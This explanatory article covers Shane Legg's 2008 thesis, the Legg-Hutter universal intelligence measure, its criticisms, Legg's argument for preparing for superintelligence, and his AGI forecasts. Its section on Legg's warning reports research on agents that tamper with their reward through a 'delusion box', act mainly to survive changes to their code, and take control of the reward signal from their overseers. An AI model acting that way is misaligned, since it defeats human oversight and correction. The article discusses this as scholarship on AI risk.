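# Shane Legg's 2008 thesis "Machine Super Intelligence": its definition of intelligence, its warning, and what followed

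## The thesis and its measure of machine intelligence

*Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) is the doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg did the research at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano, Switzerland, supervised by Marcus Hutter. He defended the thesis at the University of Lugano (USI) on 17 June 2008. USI's notice of the defence (2008) lists five committee members, including Hutter and the co-advisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA.

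The thesis is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised in the late 1990s. Given unlimited computing power, AIXI would learn to behave optimally in a very wide range of settings. No real computer could run it, and Legg used it mainly to work out what superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human level, would be. One result was a formula that gives every possible agent a single number for its intelligence.

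The thesis has seven chapters. Chapter 1 surveys definitions and tests of intelligence for people, animals and machines, and Chapter 2 explains AIXI for readers who find Hutter's papers hard to follow. Chapter 3 sorts environments into classes and identifies those in which AIXI learns to behave optimally. Chapter 4 gives the formula for measuring machine intelligence. Chapter 5 proves limits on what computable predictors can do, and Chapter 6 derives a learning rule that sets its own learning rate. Chapter 7 briefly discusses superintelligent machines and whether building them is a good idea.

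In his preface, Legg credits Hutter with AIXI and with the derivation in Chapter 6, which Legg picked out of a pile of Hutter's handwritten notes, checked, tested and extended. The survey in Chapter 1, the classification in Chapter 3, the main theorems of Chapter 5 and the closing discussion are Legg's own. Credit for the formula is less clear. Legg describes its specific formulation as his own, but the chapter draws largely on a joint paper, and that paper, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), traces the measure to an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier work, with AIXI at the top. Later authors usually call the measure Legg-Hutter intelligence.

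### Agents, simplicity and AIXI

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, no strategy beats always guessing "one", but if they are biased, a cleverer agent would keep count of the results and adjust its guesses. Chess and landing an aeroplane can be described in the same way, because the framework doesn't specify what happens inside the agent or the environment.

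An agent that does not know its environment has to infer it from what it has seen, and many hypotheses will fit those observations. For example, most people expect 9 after 1, 3, 5, 7, but the expression 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 33. People who prefer 9 are applying Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the most likely.

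The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that prints 1s forever is one short line. A program that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long, so π has a higher K. No procedure can compute K in general, because there is no way to always tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the right output. K also depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, but switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complex the object.

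In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence by considering every program that might be generating it and halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Hutter's AIXI extends this to an agent whose actions affect what happens next. It starts with every computable environment as a candidate and gives each a weight of 2 to the power −K. It updates the weights as observations come in, looks ahead over all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

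Even AIXI can fail when a choice cannot be undone. If it faces two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, it can only guess, as must any agent that has not been told which door is which. Hutter's guarantee is therefore conditional. A version of AIXI built for a given class of environments converges to optimal behaviour if some agent can do so in every environment in that class.

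### Building the formula

Legg begins with informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. These differ a good deal, but most describe an individual who deals with an external situation, has a goal there, and cannot foresee everything that will happen. He condenses them into a working definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Each part of this definition then needs a mathematical counterpart.

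Legg first needs a way to give a machine a goal. Nobody can explain a goal in language to an arbitrary machine or to a dog, so he uses reward, as an animal trainer would. The environment determines when reward arrives, so the goal becomes part of the environment.

The measure must also account for whether a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. Reinforcement learning researchers usually settle this with a discount rate, but any particular rate is arbitrary. Legg instead includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Some give their rewards early and some late, so the set as a whole covers every possible preference about timing.

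Legg defines the "wide range" as all computable environments. These can involve chance, provided that a computer could calculate the probabilities. Legg defends this limit on the grounds that no law of standard physics violates it.

There remains the problem of combining infinitely many results into one. Equal weights are mathematically impossible over an infinite set, so some environments must count for more than others, and here Legg brings in Occam's razor. The result is:

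Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and E is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) lies between 0 and 1. Legg calls this score universal intelligence.

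Legg weights environments by their complexity, which is different from their difficulty. A complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy. He weights by complexity because he wants the score to credit sound reasoning over luck, and he illustrates the difference with a game. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Each time the player says "yes", they win the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying "yes", and at the thirteenth "yes" the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and players who reason that way do better across all environments when simple ones count most.

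AIXI gets the top score because it is by construction the agent with the highest expected reward in an environment drawn at random with fixed weights. That expected reward equals the average of an agent's expected rewards over all the environments, using the same weights, which is how the score is defined. Hutter's AIXI discounts future reward, so Legg has to drop the discounting and restrict AIXI to the environments in E. With that adjustment, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

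### Deep Blue below a pattern-spotter

A small example shows how steeply the weights fall. Its complexities are invented, since nobody can compute the real ones. Suppose E held only three environments: predicting the sequence 0000…, predicting the sequence 1111…, and playing chess. One agent can learn only the two sequences, while another plays perfect chess but can do nothing else.

| Environment | K (invented) | Weight | Pattern-learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
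|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0000… | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Predict 1111… | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Play chess | 20 | about 0.000001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.000001** |

To draw level, the chess machine would have to master 262,144 separate environments as complex as chess.

Legg makes the same comparison, without numbers, between a learner of this kind and Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, which ranks lower. He admits that the measure is "somewhat counter intuitive" here. He argues that the problem arises only with artificial specialists, because any human who can play chess can also spot a row of zeros. That is a fair point, but in the numerical example a machine able to do all three tasks would score 0.250001, so learning chess on top of the two patterns adds almost nothing.

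The rest of Legg's ranking is easier to accept. An agent that acts at random comes last, leaving aside agents that try to fail. A simple learner ranks above both the random agent and Deep Blue. It records the average reward after each pairing of observation and action, then picks the best action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. An agent with a longer memory ranks higher still because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward.

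Looking ahead also helps an agent. Legg imagines a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Legg argues for the order in all these comparisons, rather than calculating it, on the grounds that each new agent can exploit whatever the previous one could and something more.

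The human brain is specialised for the information that human senses deliver, and Legg wonders whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with that of some learning algorithms. That would be awkward for a definition drawn largely from accounts of human intelligence. He is more confident that AI research had gone backwards by this measure as it turned from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

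### From a definition to a test

Because K is not computable, neither is Υ. Legg defends the definition by distinguishing it from a test, and draws a comparison with randomness. Under the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's definition, an infinite sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg argues that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for good approximations.

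The thesis left the approximation to future work. Three years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced one, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth that Legg and Veness added to introduce randomness. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment that reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Random generation seldom produces any particular long program, so the sampling already weights environments by simplicity, and AIQ is an average of the rewards. Because some programs never stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. They also ran every program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that a random agent scores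 zero.

Each test used 10,000 samples for all but the slowest agent. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations, three versions of Q-learning (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI (a computable approximation to AIXI). In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Small changes to the reference machine, such as more symbols on its tape, made no qualitative difference.

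This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agents tested were all general learners whose order Legg and Veness had predicted. The test included neither humans nor a specialized system like Deep Blue, the cases where the measure is most open to doubt. It also used a single reference machine, which they call one data point.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) continues the work on practical tests by proposing a version of the C-test that uses a large language model as the reference machine. The C-test is an older test built from letter sequences of graded complexity. Legg objected that the original's questions involve no interaction, so a good sequence predictor could do very well on it and still be unable to act.

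### The choice of reference machine

The dependence on a reference machine is a deeper problem than computability, as Legg concedes in the thesis. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is an exponent in the weight, so that change multiplies or divides the weight by a fixed factor. In the example above, suppose a second machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits to describe and each of the two sequences takes 20. The chess machine now scores 0.125 and the pattern-learner about 0.000002, so a shift of 17 bits has reversed their ranking.

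Legg expected that changing from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. He also passed on Peter Dayan's suggestion that agents keep their memory from one test environment to the next, so that intelligent ones can adapt to whatever machine the tester chose.

Hutter later helped to show how bad the problem can get. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI, running on that machine, starts out almost certain that departing from the policy will end all reward. It never learns otherwise, because as long as it follows the policy, this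 environment looks exactly like one without the penalty. It departs only if the policy's expected future reward is already close to zero.

Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the tester uses another. They also showed that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. In prediction, changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors, because a wrong prediction does not alter what comes next. Leike and Hutter found no such guarantee for agents. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

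One can object that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. An obvious filter would admit only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. But this requires choosing a standard machine, and it may not exclude the contrived ones, because both programs can be short for a policy as simple as doing nothing. Dayan's suggestion also seems unlikely to help, since memory is of little use to an agent that never tries anything different. The measure therefore gives only a score relative to a stated machine, which is respectable for a benchmark but falls short of being universal.

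### Simplicity, skill and learning

Even with an agreed reference machine, giving simple environments more weight needs a justification. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but reject this weighting. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The good arguments that machine-learning researchers have for simple models concern how much computation the models need and how well their predictions generalise, and do not assume that the truth is simple.

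Kolmogorov complexity answers the charge of vagueness, but it requires choosing a reference machine. The second charge is harder to answer. Legg points out that preferring simple hypotheses is widely regarded as rational, and that standard IQ tests implicitly check for it. Also, only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity, so any set of weights with a finite total must eventually become tiny for complex environments. But that argument doesn't determine how fast the weights shrink, and Deep Blue fared badly because they halve with every added bit of complexity. Legg chose that rate, and he supports it more by appeal to convention and elegance than with evidence about the world.

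François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a different difficulty, which is that a system with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any number of tasks while hardly generalising at all. Chollet therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

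Legg's formula favors quick learners, because the agent does not know which environment it is in and reward lost while it learns lowers its score. But the formula does not penalize knowledge the agent had from the start. Legg accepts this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up ready-made answers in a gigantic table. Legg replies that if such a machine succeeded across a wide range of environments, its absurd inefficiency would not matter. Leike and Hutter show formally that an agent that only stores AIXI's first moves in a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if the table is long enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes the same gap in terms of computation, since the measure ignores how much the agent uses.

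In Chapter 1 of the thesis, Legg writes that intelligence "seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible" within the limits of the problem, which is close to Chollet's view, but by Chapter 4 learning speed is only one of several influences on the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Chollet's approach has a weakness too, because the ARC-AGI benchmarks that put it into practice may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. It also criticizes performance-based definitions for being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, but that criticism has little force against Υ, which has no pass mark.

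Legg and Hutter still use the measure, though more loosely than before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, uses it to picture a continuum. Artificial general intelligence, at roughly the level of a median person, lies some way along. Superintelligence, defined as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything, lies further on, and AIXI is the end point. The report states that it does not use the score literally.

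They also caution against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the model's architecture and training procedure together, or else be given the same training data. A specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks, and AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the set widens.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could concentrate on tasks of present and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they mention a softer version that only makes the tasks of human interest more probable. Either change would bring the scores closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, and could well rank Deep Blue above the pattern-spotter again. It would also make the measure depend on human interests, whereas Legg had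 counted being "in no way anthropocentric" among its main virtues in 2008.

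## The argument for preparing for superintelligent machines

The last chapter of the thesis leaves the mathematics behind and asks whether anyone could really build a superintelligent machine, and whether doing so is a good idea. In 2008 most AI researchers avoided the subject. Their predecessors had promised too much (Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years), and funders had cut budgets when the promises failed. Legg calls the topic "almost taboo". He doesn't try to prove that such machines will come, only that nobody can rule them out and that this is reason enough to prepare. His argument has four premises:

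1. Machines far more intelligent than people are possible.
2. There are several ways one might build them, and it is not obvious that all of them will fail.
3. The effect on humanity would be immense.
4. Moral and social thinking moves slowly, so people who wait for clear signs will start too late.

Legg concludes that even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future makes it prudent to start preparing now.

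### Faster and larger than a brain

Legg treats the brain as a physical machine. He compares the belief that it has some special ingredient, such as a non-physical consciousness, to vitalism, the old idea that living things depend on a force unknown to physics. He concedes that nobody can rule out such an ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without it. He answers the objection that a machine cannot surpass its maker by pointing out that chess and backgammon programs already beat the people who wrote them.

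The brain also works within tight limits. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of 2008 drew 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, conducts them at up to 75 metres per second and fires at most a few hundred times a second. Legg compares this with a wire on a chip, which he says carries signals at 300 million metres per second and runs at 4 billion cycles per second. His figure for the wire's speed is too high, because it is the speed of light in a vacuum, but a signal a hundred times slower would still be 40,000 times as fast as the axon's.

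These numbers measure size and speed, not intelligence. Legg therefore adds that a machine could use specialised algorithms for tasks that brains do badly, such as arithmetic and exact memory, and could copy what another machine had learned instead of studying it. This makes a good case that human ability is not the upper limit of intelligence. As Legg says, whether people can build anything more intelligent is a separate question.

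### Scaling down AIXI

Legg describes three routes to machine intelligence and says the odds of each are hard to estimate. The route closest to his own work is finding a version of AIXI that a real computer can run. By 2008, attempts to do this had made little progress. One usable program, which looked eight steps ahead, learned simple two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves.

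Chapter 5 of the thesis, whose main results Legg first published in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), helps explain the difficulty. An agent like AIXI has to predict what its environment will do, so Legg studies the simplest case, guessing the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. For example, a predictor that always predicts a repeat of the last bit will be wrong about every bit of 010101… after the first.

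Very general predictors therefore cannot be simple. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. The sequence it fails to predict must then have a complexity above n. A program only a few lines longer than the predictor can generate this sequence, so the predictor's own complexity must be roughly n or more.

Legg also shows that predictors this powerful exist, but that beyond some level of complexity nobody can prove that a particular program is one. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in a formal system until it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then prints that predictor. The search program is short, because apart from some fixed code it only has to contain the number n. Yet no program much shorter than n bits can produce such a predictor. For large n this is a contradiction, so the system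 contains no such proof. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent and sufficiently rich formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 bits, equivalent to 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorems are less restrictive than this may suggest, because they apply only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. The difficulty comes from sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. One small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, although far too slowly to be useful. An efficient algorithm could still do well on the sequences that people care about, and Legg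 thought somebody might discover one before anyone could characterise those sequences.

Legg's negative results matter more when an opponent is trying to be unpredictable. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* treats prediction as a game between two agents and shows that the game becomes an arms race in computing power when the agents have enormous resources. Hibbard's software experiments suggest that the same is true of agents with fewer resources.

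### Copying the brain, or evolving one

The second route is to simulate the brain, and especially the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language, planning and most perception. Legg points out that a simulation can work before anyone understands the whole brain, provided it reproduces the basic units and their connections faithfully. The neocortex also has much the same six-layer structure throughout, which suggests that a single learning process does many jobs. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that the visual cortex received sound and the auditory cortex received vision, each region learned to process its new input.

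An IBM group had already simulated a network on the scale of a mouse's neocortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, at one-seventh of real-time speed. The main obstacle was that no instrument could record every neuron in a sizeable area of a living brain along with all its changing connections.

The third route is artificial evolution. Nature took about 3 billion years to reach multicellular life, but programmers can skip that stage by giving an agent a ready-made virtual body. They can also select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever spreads genes. Legg suggests his own measure of intelligence as a starting point for the selection test, which would begin with very simple environments and move on to harder ones. But he admits that nobody knew how well this would work, that evolving populations tend to collapse into near-copies of one individual,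 and that the computing power might not be available for decades.

None of these routes led directly to today's leading models. The developers of these models train large artificial neural networks to predict the next piece of text in vast collections of human writing, then train them further, partly with rewards. Legg mentions neural networks in this chapter mainly in passing, in a list of techniques that might "suddenly advance in a dramatic way".

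Still, the successful method shares something with all three. It centres on sequence prediction, as AIXI does, and its networks loosely resemble networks of neurons. Legg also stressed that evolution needs a measure of success that is reliable, smooth and points in the right direction, because even problems with very many variables can then become fairly easy. Prediction error on text turned out to be such a measure. His account leaves out human writing, which gave the models a great deal of knowledge that an evolved agent would have had to discover for itself.

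Progress has also been largely experimental, but it would be a stretch to say the theorems predicted this. Researchers experiment because they lack a good theory of these networks, not because they have reached a proven limit. In any case, Legg's second premise has held up well, though it was a weak one, since it required only that failure was not certain.

### The intelligence explosion

Legg expects that once someone credibly demonstrates general intelligence in a machine, a much larger machine will "for sure" follow shortly. He then quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

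Good's starting point already had some support in 2008. Legg notes earlier in the chapter that programs had found powerful new designs their programmers had never thought of.

An explosion also requires that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. If each round of redesign brings half the gain of the one before, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. If each gain is instead 10 per cent larger than the last, the tenth is more than twice the first, and the total grows without limit. Good's argument does not establish which case is real.

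In a 2011 interview, Legg said that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. AIXI's planning method is an example. If every step offers two actions, each with two possible responses, the number of futures to examine quadruples with each step, so a computer a thousand times faster could look only about five steps further ahead.

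In the same interview, Legg thought it more likely that the people who understood the first human-level system would scale it up well beyond human level before it began to improve itself. If so, people would have a period in which they could still decide to stop.

The third premise doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Legg's more basic reason for it is that humans dominate the Earth through intelligence rather than size, strength or speed. Even machines that passed human ability slowly would end that advantage, though people would have more time to respond.

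### How far the warning goes

The warning takes up about two pages. Legg writes that machine intelligence could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", and that careful preparation might prevent disaster and lead to an age of prosperity. He recommends the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem. He does not explain how a machine would cause harm, how likely a disaster is, or when it might happen.

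Legg comes closest to an explanation when he comments on Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts. He finds it perhaps too pessimistic about human nature and suggests instead that "power amplifies intention".

That fits his definition of intelligence, which does not depend on what goals an agent pursues. An agent with a very high score would be good at pursuing almost any goal, helpful or harmful. The definition therefore supports the claim that a superintelligent machine would be powerful, but not that its goals would be bad or that its designers' good intentions would go wrong.

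Later work on agents like AIXI filled part of this gap. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

Their argument compares the agent's expected reward from using the box with its expected reward from leaving it alone. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P, and leaving it alone gives at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

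Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's code. An agent with a working box has nothing more to gain, but it can lose everything if the environment replaces its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only task is to survive. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment would not keep using the box.

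Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Such an agent gains nothing by deceiving its own sensors.

Hutter later reached a stronger conclusion. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work out its goal from its rewards. If the owner of a cleaning robot presses a button whenever the floor is clean, the robot can conclude that the goal is a clean floor or that it is the reward signal itself, because its past observations fit both. A sufficiently advanced agent then has an incentive to take control of the signal. In an article for the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would likely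 be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The result assumes, among other things, that the agent plans its actions in an unknown environment to achieve a goal it has learned. It is unclear how well this describes today's language models, because training with rewards shapes a model's behaviour but need not produce an agent that plans to obtain reward. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, such as making agents short-sighted or risk-averse, or having them imitate people, but they have concerns about each.

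Legg first gave a number for the danger in the 2011 interview, when he was asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, closely followed by an engineered pathogen. His figures were for badly built AI, so his overall estimate may have been lower, but even a fraction of 5% would be enough for the argument for preparing, which requires only a small probability.

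### Starting before the machines exist

To support his fourth premise, Legg observes that societies have often dealt with the effects of a technology only after it arrived, and that people debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. United States law on advanced AI fits this pattern. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and that similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer described three major federal proposals, none of which had become law.

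Ethical and technical discussion began much earlier, as Legg's chapter shows. Legislators had years of warnings but acted only once the systems existed, which suggests that early discussion is not enough.

Legg also does not fully justify the step from a small probability to a duty to prepare. He does not say how small a probability would still count, or how much preparation it would justify. A few months after he defended the thesis, commenters debated this under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. One compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite payoff outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Another replied that the probability does matter, because if the risk from AI were low enough, the money would do more good against asteroid impacts, where the risk is measurable and the remedies are clearer. Legg avoids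 most of this difficulty because he asks mainly for serious thought, which requires few resources.

It is harder to say what anyone could usefully work out in advance. One goal was to prove mathematically that an AI would be "friendly", meaning safe for people however intelligent it became. In a 2006 blog post quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Legg said he suspected that such a proof was impossible for arbitrarily powerful systems, but he called the question open. He also complained that nobody had formally defined "friendly". According to *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (Artir, 2016), Legg thought at about that time that he had the outline of an impossibility proof, but it did not hold up.

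The Chapter 5 theorem does not fill the gap. It shows that nobody can prove that certain predictors are powerful, but as a commenter on Artir's post pointed out, a safety proof could assume that a system is powerful and show only that it would do no harm. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proved that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. This supports Legg's suspicion about a general test, but it does not rule out a proof for one carefully chosen design, or evidence short of proof, which engineers rely on for bridges and aircraft.

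By 2011 Legg's doubts extended beyond proofs of safety. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before trying to build general intelligence, he described "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky", though he thought some theoretical questions were worth studying. This is in tension with the thesis, which says that people need to be working seriously on the issues now. The two positions are compatible if early work means clarifying the questions and building a community of researchers, but together they leave little hope of a finished solution in time.

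Legg seems to have accepted that. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a London talk in which he predicted that research groups would be running promising brain-like systems on supercomputers before anyone had a practical theory of friendly AI. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Legg had already argued that a group which insisted on solving safety first would probably miss important things, because it had no concrete design to study, and would probably lose the race to build the first powerful system. Yudkowsky replied that safety research was research on general intelligence that ruled out unstable designs. Another commenter added that there was no point in building such a system sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

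Legg answered that he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He wrote that his aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This aim suits people who expect to build the first such system or to have some influence over those who do.

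## Legg's forecasts of human-level AI

Legg's well-known prediction of human-level AI by 2028 does not appear in his thesis. In the thesis, he declined to argue about exactly when intelligent machines would arrive and gave a waiting time only for hardware. A human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a capacity of about 10¹⁶ operations per second. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, performed 10¹⁵, and engineers were already designing machines ten times as fast. Legg wrote that if the estimate for the brain was 100 times too low, a powerful enough computer was ten years away.

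Legg called the estimate crude. Molecular neuroscientists tended to think the brain did far more computing than the estimate implied, while some theorists thought it might do less. He also wrote that nobody could predict when a theoretical breakthrough would come. Yet he later said he had been predicting 2025 throughout the years he wrote the thesis.

### The forecast of 2009

Legg used to review his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. In his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. He now tried to give a more precise estimate, in which the most likely year was still about 2025, the mean was 2028, and 90% of the probability fell between 2018 and 2036.

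He based this partly on a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. If the trend roughly held, machines would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and they seemed to be heading for 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help with the search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

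The rest of his case came from neuroscience, which he was then learning at University College London. Experiments suggested that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, an AI method in which an agent keeps correcting its estimate of future reward. Leading researchers told Legg that they already had a good idea how this system worked. He thought each such finding narrowed the range of designs an AI researcher has to search. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would be much help for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to do the cortex's job in a general AI.

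That guess looks roughly right. Researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017. But it was not among the techniques Legg listed, and it drew little on the brain research that had made him more confident.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments that anyone giving 90% to an 18-year window needs to explain why other well-informed people disagree. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, general AI and the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and cognitive science, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he did not expect much help from cognitive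 science.

Shulman made the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg's reply may explain why most people's estimates differed from his, but it gives no reason to think the missing algorithms would be found by 2036. Faster computers and a better understanding of reward in the brain do not show how hard the rest of the problem is.

### Mean, median and mode

The mode, median and mean can each summarize a forecast like this. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The mean, or expected year, is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probabilities. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes first and the mean last, because a small chance of a very late arrival raises the mean without changing the mode. Legg gave this explanation in 2009 for why his mean, 2028, was later than his mode, 2025.

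The date 2028 recurs in his later statements, but its meaning changes.

| Date | Target | Forecast | Role of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | Mean |
| 2011 interview | Human-level AI | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Median |
| December 2011 | Human-level AI | Log-normal curve, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Mean |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | Median |
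| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Median |
| November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Deadline |

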